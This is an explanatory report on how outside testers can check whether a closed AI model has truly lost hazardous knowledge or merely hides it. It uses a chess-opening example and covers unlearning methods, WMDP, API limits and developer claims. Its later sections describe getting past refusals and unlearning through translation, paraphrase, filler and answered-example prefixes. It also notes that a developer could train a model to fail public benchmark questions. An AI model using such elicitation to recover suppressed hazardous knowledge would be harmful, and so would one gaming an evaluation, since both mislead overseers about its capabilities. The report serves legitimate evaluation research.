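# Testing from outside whether a closed AI model has lost hazardous knowledge

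## What a removal claim means and what an outsider can reach

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it calculates from the text so far. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, some of which could help a person break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Some developers say they have reduced such hazardous knowledge in a model or kept it out from the start. If the model is closed, outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, so a researcher, customer or government office that wants to check the claim has to send questions to the service and study what it returns.

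### A model that fails questions about chess

As a harmless example of the difficulty, suppose a developer announces that its model has lost its knowledge of sixty chess openings, the standard sequences of first moves. One is the Caro-Kann Defence, in which White moves the king's pawn two squares and Black replies by moving the pawn in front of the queenside bishop one square. A tester asks for Black's first move in the Caro-Kann, then asks similar questions about the other fifty-nine, and nearly all the answers are wrong.

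A model that gives wrong answers about chess openings may never have learned them, because the developer left chess books out of its training text. It may have learned them before further training destroyed the knowledge. Or it may still have the knowledge but not produce it when asked in the ordinary way. The tester sees the same wrong answers in all three cases. But only in the third case could a cleverer question or a little retraining bring the openings back, and someone who wanted them badly enough would try both.

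A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The weights hold everything the model retains from its training text. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from the weights and the user's text each time it runs. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection. Fine-tuning is any later, shorter training on chosen examples, and it also changes the weights. Developers use fine-tuning to teach refusal, a reply that declines the request ("I can't help with that"). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use and notes that adversarial prompts can get around it.

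Removal means that the weights no longer hold the knowledge, so recovering it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. Under suppression, the weights still hold the knowledge, but the model or the software around it does not normally give it out. Unlearning, further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge, may result in either. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning research, sorts the known methods by whether their inventors were aiming for removal or suppression, and warns that many methods aimed at removal may in practice only suppress.

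Removal has to mean more than a failure to answer questions about the openings, because refusal training can make a model decline to discuss a subject it still knows. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, require that nobody can get the information back by fine-tuning, by probing (training a small classifier to read answers out of the activations) or by any other strategy. No model could literally meet that standard, since anyone who can train a model can teach it the Caro-Kann out of a book. The standard becomes achievable if testers compare the model with a never-taught baseline, a similar model that never saw the openings in training. Suppose the baseline needs two thousand examples to learn sixty openings. If the tested model needs about as many, the tester has taught it something new, but if it has all sixty back after fifty examples, it already had most of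 that knowledge.

Ren and colleagues also use a model without the knowledge as their ideal, but they compare outputs. They write *p\** for the output distribution of a model retrained without the forget set (the texts or facts that the model should have lost), and they define unlearning as the search for a model whose output distribution is as close to *p\** as possible. This definition has the advantage of covering what people actually see. However, it doesn't directly cover the weights, and two models can give matching outputs while only one holds the knowledge.

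The difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters even if outsiders cannot get at the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that filtering harmful knowledge may require only suppression, whereas data protection law may demand removal. But Li and colleagues argue that unlearning makes a model safer because a user who jailbreaks it (gets past its refusals with a crafted prompt) finds nothing useful. That argument works for removal, but a suppressed model is safe only against attacks that fail to undo the suppression, and nobody can list all future attacks. A developer that claims removal is therefore promising much more than one that says its model performs badly on hazardous questions, and its evidence should be correspondingly better.

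### What a closed service offers

Developers sell access to closed models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's program sends text and settings, and the service returns a reply. The settings a developer allows determine what a tester can do, and in 2026 the newest models accept fewer settings than their predecessors did.

Every service returns text answers, and a tester with a budget can collect thousands of them. Nearly every service also accepts system instructions, a standing text placed before the conversation that sets the model's role or the format of its replies. A tester can use them to ask for single-letter answers or to set up a chess lesson before the first question. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not let customers of Claude Fable 5.1 write the opening words of the model's reply, a technique known as prefill that can get a model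 to answer when it would otherwise refuse. Its guide recommends system instructions instead.

Temperature is a number that sets how randomly a model chooses each piece of text. Near zero, the model almost always picks the likeliest continuation, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. Temperature used to be a routine setting, but according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom value for it. The model also accepts no custom value for top_p, a related setting that limits the choice to the likeliest continuations. The documentation for LiteLLM, software that passes requests to many developers' models, lists the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1. A tester can still ask one question many times, but only at the randomness the developer has chosen.

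Some services also report log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text. If the model gives the correct Caro-Kann reply a probability of 0.2, the natural logarithm is about −1.6; at a probability of 0.001 it is about −6.9. These figures can show a tester that the right move was a close second choice even when the written answer was wrong. They too are becoming scarce. GPT-6 Astra does not report them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, developers quote an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Anthropic runs an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's service, and its documentation in 2025 listed the log-probability setting as ignored. A later version of the documentation warns that the interface silently ignores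 most fields it does not support, so a careless tester could believe a setting had taken effect when it had not.

Hosted fine-tuning is the rarest of these kinds of access and the most powerful for this purpose. The customer supplies examples, the developer's servers train the model on them, and the customer uses the changed model without receiving its weights. OpenAI closed this service in May 2026 to organizations that had not used it before. In July it stopped accepting new training jobs from existing customers that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027 it will accept none from its remaining self-serve customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Tessl (2026), a software company, reported on its blog that Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini through its Vertex AI platform and that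 customers can fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, so an outsider planning such a test would need to check which models each platform accepts.

None of this is white-box access, which would let a researcher inspect the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or retrain a copy without the developer's permission. Li and colleagues (2024) assumed that an attacker using an API would see the output text and the logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities) but no activations. Outsiders now get even less access than that to a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

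### The model and the system around it

A reply from a closed service can depend on more than the model, because the developer may run filters that check the user's text before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes monitoring of GPT-6 Astra that can stop a conversation for review, and a dashboard that shows customers which requests the service has blocked. A tester can learn nothing about the weights from such a block. If a filter stopped every message containing "Caro-Kann", the weights could still contain knowledge of that chess opening.

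Search tools cause the opposite mistake. A model with web search may recite an opening it never learned, so anyone testing the model itself has to turn search off, or at least find out whether the service used it.

A third complication is routing, which sends requests under one name to different models. Requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI regularly changes the model behind "chat-latest", so two tests of "chat-latest" a month apart may be tests of different weights. Developers may also deliberately give different customers different models. Li and colleagues recommend giving the public an unlearned model while approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, get the original. OpenAI already runs approval schemes for specialized models in biology and cybersecurity. Under such an arrangement, a removal claim can be true of the public model while the same company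 serves another model that still has the hazardous knowledge. A claim worth testing specifies the exact version it covers and whether it applies to the model alone or the whole service.

### The WMDP benchmark and its limits

For real hazards, the usual substitute for the chess quiz is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li and colleagues released in 2024. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports roughly 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

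The questions are a proxy because publishing a quiz on how to build weapons would itself be dangerous. The specialists instead asked about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge, and removed any questions they judged sensitive. To check that the proxy works, they kept 122 of the removed biology questions private and tested two models on them. Both models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology, though it comes from two models and a single unlearning method.

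A model that guesses blindly gets 25%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the share *k* of questions it knows follows from its accuracy *a*:

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the biology questions before Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method and 29.3% afterwards. Corrected for guessing, those scores imply that it knew about 54% of the answers before and about 6% after. Guessing on some 1,500 questions would score within about two points of 25% in 95% of trials, so 29.3% is low but probably not chance. The extra points could come from hazardous knowledge that survived or from common sense in ruling out implausible options. It is hard to tell which without a comparable model that was never taught the material.

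How the tester reads the answer also affects the score. Li and colleagues compared the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, which forces an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. Where a service reports no log-probabilities, the tester has to rely on the written reply. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version of the test, tells the model to reply with one letter and calculates simple accuracy. A refusal therefore earns nothing, which can push the score below chance (25%). Doshi and Stickland found that one model, after unlearning, got only 3% of the WMDP biology questions right, but 59% of those it answered, so it answered about one question in twenty, perhaps the easier ones. Even so, a score far below 25% suggests that the model is not answering, and is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

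Li and colleagues acknowledge most of WMDP's limitations. Its questions stay fixed as threats change. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than understanding. WMDP has also been public since 2024, so a developer could train a model to fail its questions while keeping related knowledge.

The most serious gap is between knowing facts and helping somebody do harm. A high-scoring model may be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps. The test does not show whether the model would give a user the information in a helpful form when needed, and it leaves out the user's skill, equipment and materials. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment less of an obstacle in future. That is a reason to measure knowledge, but a quiz score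 still does not measure danger. They also state that a low-scoring model likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. This claim calls for caution because, as their paper points out, an unlearned model might retain the knowledge and refuse to answer. They probed the model's activations to check for this, which an outsider testing a closed model cannot do.

Outside tests of a removal claim therefore have to address two questions. Can anyone still get the knowledge out of the model, and with how much effort? And do the weights still hold it? If the tester gets the Caro-Kann and the other openings from the model with search switched off and without having supplied them, the answer to both is yes. If every attempt fails, the tester has learned how well the model resists those attempts, but not whether the openings are still in the weights.

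## How developers remove or hide knowledge, and what they claim

A developer who wants a model to fail tests of hazardous knowledge can either retrain the finished model or choose its training data to leave that knowledge out. Each method fails in its own way, so a tester who knows which one the developer used can make a fair guess at what leftover knowledge would look like.

### Making the right answer unlikely

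Ordinary training adjusts the weights so that the model gives its training text a higher probability. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. Suppose one item pairs the prompt *x*, "In the Caro-Kann, Black's first move is", with the continuation *y*, the correct pawn move. Each training step changes the weights so that *y* becomes less likely after *x*. If P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the continuation, the developer minimizes

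GA loss = average over the forget set of log P(y | x)

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because its loss depends on the logarithm of a probability, which has no lower limit. Training can push the probability of the pawn move from 0.2 (logarithm −1.6) to 0.001 (−6.9) to one in a million (−13.8), and the loss keeps improving. But the weights that store chess are also used for other tasks, so a long run of gradient ascent ruins the model's ordinary writing as well as its chess openings, which researchers call catastrophic collapse. Developers usually add a retain term, a second loss that rewards normal performance on harmless text, but this doesn't put a limit on the first loss.

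*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a replacement for this loss, known as NPO. It borrows from preference optimization, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers after people have picked the better one. A forget set contains only bad answers, so NPO drops the half of the formula that deals with good ones. It also keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the reference model, for comparison. If *r* is P(y | x) divided by the probability that the reference model gives to the same text, then

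NPO loss = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which includes NPO among its comparison methods, sets β at 0.9. As *r* falls towards zero the loss also falls towards zero, and it can go no lower. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this floor with making the training more stable.

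Differentiating the loss shows that each NPO step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. When the probability of the Caro-Kann move has dropped from 0.2 to 0.001, *r* is 0.005 and the multiplier is about 0.017, so training on that item has almost stopped. If β is close to zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and this slowdown disappears.

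Both losses depend only on the probability of particular texts. Training can therefore lower them by stopping the model from writing the right move while its weights still hold it, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* describes NPO as suppressing the likelihood of unwanted content. If training removed the opening, the model should treat the right move as a model ignorant of chess would, as one plausible reply among many. If training only hid the opening, the right move may appear less often than the wrong ones, because training lowered the probability of that move in particular. Black has twenty legal replies to the king's pawn. A model that readily offers nineteen of them and never the correct one still contains the answer, because the missing move identifies it. The equivalent on a four-option multiple-choice test is a score well below 25% on the questions the model answers, excluding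 refusals.

Maximum-entropy unlearning (MaxEnt) trains the model to be uncertain about forget-set text by rewarding it for spreading its probability evenly over all possible next pieces of text. A retain term protects performance elsewhere. Here too the result can differ from real ignorance. A model that has never read about chess still expects an English sentence to continue in English, so a completely flat prediction on chess text would be a sign of training against chess.

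### Scrambling the activations

A language model computes in layers, and each layer takes in the activations of the layer before and passes new ones on. The unlearning method that Li and colleagues applied to Zephyr-7B acts on these activations. They called it Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The developer picks one layer, draws a random direction *u* and keeps it fixed throughout. Training then minimizes

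RMU loss = average over hazardous text of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary text of ‖h − h₀‖²

where *h* stands for the layer's activations at each piece of text, *h₀* for the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, *c* for a number that sets how far to push and α for the weight of the second term. The first term drives the activations on hazardous text towards the same arbitrary point, whatever the text is about. The second keeps the activations on other text where they were. Li and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it.

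In the chess example, the later layers would receive much the same noise for every question about an opening, so the model would answer wrongly or write nonsense. But RMU leaves most of the weights unchanged, and its loss doesn't measure whether they still hold the openings. Garbled text doesn't show whether the knowledge survived, because RMU would produce it in either case.

A tester can tell whether RMU removed the chess openings or hid them by looking at how the model fails. If RMU removed them, questions that avoid triggering the scrambling should get no better answers than other questions, and reteaching the openings should take about as long as teaching them to a model that never learned them. If RMU hid them, the model would write normally about chess history, break down when an opening comes up, and recover quickly once a little training undoes the redirection. Published evidence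 suggests that methods applied to a finished model hide knowledge rather than remove it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) cite a series of papers in which a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning defeated current unlearning methods, and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it in pretraining.

### Leaving the text out

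Pretraining data filtering avoids that problem by keeping the knowledge out. In document filtering, the developer runs a classifier or a list of banned terms over the training data and removes every document that looks hazardous. A strict filter also discards much harmless science, but loosening it lets hazardous material through.

Filtering out whole documents is imprecise. For example, a model could learn the first moves of the Caro-Kann, a chess opening, from a scene in a novel that isn't about chess. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, picked up basic French from a training collection of English documents because some of them quoted French phrases. They therefore filtered individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In one version, called loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In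 the other, called removal, the developer also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them, but this leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (weights) on educational web text. With the 521-million-parameter models, they varied the share of tokens filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same damage to medical ability, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did.

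They expressed the effect as a compute slowdown, the factor by which an unfiltered model's training compute would have to be cut for it to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, this factor was above 7,000 for token removal and around 30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance.

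These results are strong, but they come from a proxy subject and a 1.8-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than anything a leading company sells. A field as large as medicine may be easier to mark out than the few facts that matter for a weapon. Labeling errors also matter, because a model that learns efficiently may need only a handful of missed examples to learn what the filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford found that a low-quality classifier could still work if they set it to discard more text and had enough pretraining compute.

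After training to refuse medical questions, the models with token filtering learned to refuse better than the unfiltered model did. A refusal therefore doesn't show a tester that the model could have answered. A developer can, for example, train a model to decline questions about the Caro-Kann that it lacks the knowledge to answer.

When filtering works, the model never learned the hazardous knowledge, so there is nothing to suppress. Its mistakes about chess openings should look like ordinary guesses, it should do no better when the tester rewords the question, and it should need about as much teaching as any other beginner (the section on relearning tests covers how filtered models hold up under retraining). When filtering fails, some of the material gets through to the model. A tester would then expect patchy knowledge, with the model still knowing famous openings that people mention in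 passing but not obscure ones. It helps to ask about names and conventions that can't be worked out. A capable model may find a sensible reply to the king's pawn from the rules of chess alone, but it can't deduce that the reply is called the Caro-Kann.

### Confining a subject to parts that can be deleted

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, so a company that wanted a public version without virology knowledge and a laboratory version with it would have to pay for two large training runs. In July 2026, researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*).

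GRAM adds small extra groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model, with one group per restricted subject. The large core of the model is always active. The output of the part of the layer that GRAM changes is a sum,

output = core(input) + m₁ × module₁(input) + m₂ × module₂(input) + …

where each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When a batch of virology text comes up in training, the core and the virology module work together to predict it, and the virology module always learns from the result. The core learns from it only some of the time. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which the general weights stay frozen during this step. In the experiments on realistic data, Roland and colleagues let the core learn from virology text with a probability of one half. On ordinary text they sometimes switched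 on a module at random, so that the core would work equally well with or without it. After training, the developer deletes the virology module and serves what remains. Four modules allow sixteen combinations from one training run.

How often the core learns from restricted text determines how good the separation is. To measure it, Roland and colleagues used a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training step at which an ordinary model matched the tested model) / (all the ordinary model's training steps)

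The ratio compares the tested model with an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 1 means that the two predict a type of text equally well, and 0.5 means that the tested model predicts it as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. On two million synthetic children's stories sorted by topic, the ratio for deleted topics was 0.69 if the core never learned from them and 0.89 if it always did. After a little fine-tuning on the deleted topics, the ratios rose to 0.78 and 0.97. When the core learned from everything, the developer did delete a module, but this removed little of the knowledge.

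The same story collection allows a comparison between methods. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 story passages from each removed topic and recomputed the ratios:

| Method | Ratio on removed topics | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, module deleted | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models were trained without any stories on the removed topics and still reached 0.78, because predicting a story about aliens takes mostly the same knowledge as predicting any other children's story. Their score is therefore a baseline for a model that doesn't know the topic, and GRAM came very close to it both before and after the fine-tuning. MaxEnt started a little higher and recovered almost everything with fine-tuning, as a tester should expect if unlearning has only hidden the knowledge.

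Roland and colleagues then trained models of 800 million parameters on web text, computer code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialized code. The training data had about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million for each restricted subject. To test for relearning, they fine-tuned the models on roughly half a million tokens per subject and kept the best result from up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as data filtering, and fine-tuning again reversed most of what MaxEnt had achieved.

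GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. With labels on only half the data, filtering treated unlabelled virology papers as ordinary text, and its ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialized in a subject, most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject also goes into that module, but they haven't confirmed this.

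Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As models grew, deleting the virology module left them further behind an ordinary model of the same size, and retraining recovered less. Retraining recovered less partly because the relearning sample stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew with the model. The sample equalled about a fifth of the original virology text at the smallest size and about one five-hundredth at the largest. They acknowledge that someone with more data would recover more. On Anthropic's alignment blog, they add that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. They made only one training run at each of the two largest sizes.

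All these measurements are of text prediction. Nobody has shown how well GRAM works after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training could strengthen or weaken the separation. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

If a company did sell access to such a model, a tester should see much the same signs as with filtering, provided the company had deleted the right module and the core had learned little of the subject. Fast recovery would suggest that some knowledge remained in the core. But an outside tester couldn't tell whether the company had deleted the module or only switched it off. Turning a module's contribution up from zero to one restores the knowledge in full, so the company may still hold everything that its public version lacks.

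### What Anthropic said about Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, a week after announcing that it would limit access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. The release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, says the model's cyber capabilities are less advanced than those of Mythos Preview. It adds that during training the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to lower them while sparing others. It doesn't describe the method or estimate the effect.

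Press coverage made this modest claim sound firmer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* described Anthropic in a heading as deliberately throttling cyber capabilities, although its text reported that the company had tried this experimentally.

The test results show little sign of a reduction compared with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's 232-page system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's testing), gives these figures:

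| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym, flaws in real software | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox 147, full exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox 147, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | not given |

Cybench is nearly useless for this comparison because both Opus models score close to the maximum. The one-point drop on CyberGym could easily be noise. On Firefox, the newer model partly succeeded about twice as often as the older one.

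The experiment may have had some effect. Anthropic reported notable gains in software engineering, and a model that gets better at programming would normally get better at finding and exploiting flaws in programs. A differential reduction would therefore produce flat cyber scores alongside rising coding scores. The same pattern could also appear if the coding gains had not carried over to cyber tasks, or if the tests were too easy to detect an improvement. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way but without the reduction efforts, and its announcement mentions no such version.

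Later system cards suggest that cyber ability kept growing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, the model did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, and about the same with safeguards. An outsider testing only the version with safeguards would have missed this improvement.

According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, released in July, identified software flaws about as well as the stronger Mythos 5 but exploited them much less often. That gap could come from holding back some of the training or from Opus 5 being weaker at long tasks. Opus 5 did fall behind Mythos 5 on two exploitation tests when both had six hours instead of two. Anthropic says two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it has released, and that Mythos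 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests.

Models with different names may not have been trained separately. For example, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new language model.

### What developers say about weapons data

Anthropic has published research on removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The public descriptions of its products are much vaguer. In the October 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) states that it used several data cleaning and filtering methods for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, "including deduplication and classification". Deduplication means discarding repeated copies of a text. Classification could mean removing weapons papers or removing spam, and the summaries don't specify which. The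 Opus 4.8 system card uses nearly the same words.

On the Hub, Anthropic also says it treats both models as having reached its CB-1 threshold, meaning they could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. It therefore runs automated filters to detect and block such requests, and does not rely on its data filtering having removed the knowledge. In its post on GRAM, Anthropic also acknowledges that refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs do not change the stored knowledge.

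The evidence for OpenAI and Google is thinner. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Google's Gemma team. This general description doesn't establish whether the filtering targeted weapons, how much text the companies removed or how it affected what their models know.

### From refusing to no longer knowing

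Developers make claims of very different strength about hazardous knowledge, and an observation that would sink one may leave another untouched.

The weakest claim is that a model refuses requests. Anthropic reports that Haiku 5.5 turned down 84.3% of a set of 61 prohibited coding requests, each sent ten times, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5. A tester could contradict such a figure by sending the same requests and getting a clearly lower refusal rate. If a developer claimed that its model always refuses, one helpful answer would disprove the claim. Neither result would show whether the knowledge had been removed.

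A claim that a model scores lower is stronger, but it means little without a named test and comparison model. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, but it scored 96% on Cybench, the same as Opus 4.6, so a claim that it scored lower than Opus 4.6 on that test would have been false. Better instructions or more attempts can also overturn the claim by raising the weaker model's score to match the stronger one's. A lower score also doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, since the MaxEnt models scored lower on the removed topics until 75 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of their original performance.

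A developer that says it trained a model on less hazardous text is describing its own process, which outsiders can't inspect. If a developer claims to have filtered out chess books, correct answers about the Caro-Kann, a chess opening, wouldn't contradict it, because the model could have learned the opening from a novel. Better evidence against the claim would be a long, word-for-word passage from a chess book the developer says it excluded, provided the passage doesn't appear elsewhere. The Opus 4.7 statement is a weaker claim because it reports an experiment, and no answer from the model could show that the experiment never took place.

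The strongest claim, that a model no longer knows the subject or never did, is also the easiest to contradict. With search switched off, a tester needs only to find correct answers that guessing and reasoning can't explain, or to show that light retraining restores the knowledge much faster than a model that was never taught it could learn it. Anthropic does not make this claim about a model on sale in any of the statements described above, and the available evidence on OpenAI and Google shows only basic filtering. Explicit claims of removal in closed models appear to be rare, although that impression rests mostly on one company's documents. Roland and colleagues made the closest claim, about small research models that they could retrain at will and compare with models that had never seen the material.

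## Asking for the same knowledge in different forms

To make a model unlearn a subject, developers train it on particular texts and use particular questions to decide when to stop. The unlearning often works better on those texts and questions than on the subject as a whole. An outside tester can look for this gap without special access by asking for the same fact in forms the developer may never have tried.

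### Why forgetting follows the wording

Training with NPO on the Caro-Kann item lowers P(y | x), the probability of the correct pawn move *y* after the prompt *x*. The loss has no term for P(y | x′), where *x′* is another question with the same answer, such as "How does Black reply in the opening that Horatio Caro and Marcus Kann analysed?" The second probability falls only to the extent that the model uses the same weights in the same way to answer both questions. It probably falls somewhat, but the training doesn't ensure that it falls far enough.

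RMU trains on whole passages, so it should depend less on phrasing. But it scrambles activations that resemble those of the passages, and a question in plain words or another language may not produce closely similar activations. Doshi and Stickland suspected that technical vocabulary triggered the failure, so they replaced technical terms with common words.

The way researchers choose the finished model adds to the problem. For most of their models, Doshi and Stickland saved copies during unlearning and kept one that scored below 20% on plain multiple-choice questions but still did acceptably on general tests. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) also tuned their training settings to lower multiple-choice scores as much as possible with the least damage elsewhere. A model chosen this way is certain to fail that form of question, but the selection doesn't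 check whether it fails other forms. Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cascade* that an unlearned model may reject the original question and still answer a paraphrase.

### Rewording, translation and filler

The simplest probes ask the same question in a different form. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) turns each question into seven variants. Two are translations, into French and Spanish. Another shuffles the words into an unnatural order, and another puts unrelated but plausible text before the question. Of the other three, one opens with a short command such as "Identify:", one states something false and asks for a correction, and one turns the question into a riddle. For a question about the Caro-Kann chess opening, the false statement might be that Black replies by moving a knight.

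Each reworded question has to remain answerable, because otherwise a failure to answer it is not evidence that the model has lost the knowledge. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can drop facts from their stored memory, uses a second language model to discard questions that have become unanswerable.

Doshi and Stickland ran the best-known early experiment of this kind, on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, another small open model. They unlearned biology or cybersecurity with RMU and with LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent with a term protecting ordinary text. Then they translated the questions, rewrote them as poems, removed jargon, added filler, or put five answered exam questions from another subject in front. Across twelve combinations of model, method and question set, adding the answered questions worked best in five, translation in five, and removing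 jargon in one. In the remaining one, none of the changes beat the original wording.

Their headline result is an accuracy gain of up to 1,750%. It comes from a Llama model that went from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity questions after translation into Farsi, which is still below the 25% that blind guessing earns. To see what happened, it helps to divide accuracy over all questions by accuracy on the questions the model answered, which gives the share it answered:

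| Unlearned model and questions | Version | Right, all questions | Share answered | Right, when answering | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | Plain | 1.0% | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| | Farsi | 17.8% | 38% | 47% | |
| Llama, LLMU, biology | Plain | 3.0% | 5% | 59% | 71% |
| | Hindi | 37.4% | 77% | 49% | |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | Plain | 14.6% | 37% | 39% | 66% |
| | Hindi | 29.3% | 91% | 32% | |

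In all three cases, translation mainly made the model answer more often. The answers the Llama model gave to cybersecurity questions in Farsi were about as good as the original model's, which points to suppression. The Zephyr model, by contrast, answered nearly everything in Hindi but got only 32% right. After correcting for guessing, that means it knew the answer to about one question in ten. Translation doubled its overall accuracy, so someone who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that its knowledge had returned.

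Diamant and colleagues also put answered questions before the real one, but this mostly failed to recover the knowledge. After four of their five unlearning methods, Llama-3-8B still scored near 25% on biology, about what guessing would give. Scores rarely fell far below 25% even without the examples, so their scoring probably forced the model to choose a letter. If so, the two results agree, because examples can get a model to answer when it otherwise wouldn't, but they can't help when the scoring already forces an answer.

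The one clear exception was ELM, which trains a model to avoid the wording that would mark it as an expert. A Zephyr model unlearned with ELM scored 27% on plain biology questions and 56% after examples from school and college biology. Examples from the hazardous question set raised its score only to 40%. A tester can therefore start with harmless examples, which may work better than hazardous ones.

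### Changing the form of the answer

A model can fail to write the name of a move but still pick it from a list or confirm it when asked yes or no. The tester can ask for free text, a single letter, a yes or no, or the end of a half-written sentence. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) puts each multiple-choice question into six layouts. One differs from the standard layout only in its line breaks, and another reminds the model to choose a fifth option, "I don't know", if it is unsure. Layouts matter because a developer may have trained the model on only one of them.

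Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than recalling it, because the list contains it. A list also makes a guess more likely to be correct. Yes-or-no questions are an even less reliable test, because a model that agrees with every suggestion will get them all right unless the tester includes some false ones.

### Using the fact as a step, and taking several turns

A question can also require the fact without asking for it. Suppose White opens with the king's pawn, Black answers with the Caro-Kann, and the tester asks where Black's queenside knight could go on the next turn. At the start of a game this knight can move to two squares, one at the edge of the board and one directly in front of the queenside bishop's pawn. The Caro-Kann moves that pawn onto the second square, so only the edge square is left. A model that plays chess but doesn't know the opening would probably name both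 squares.

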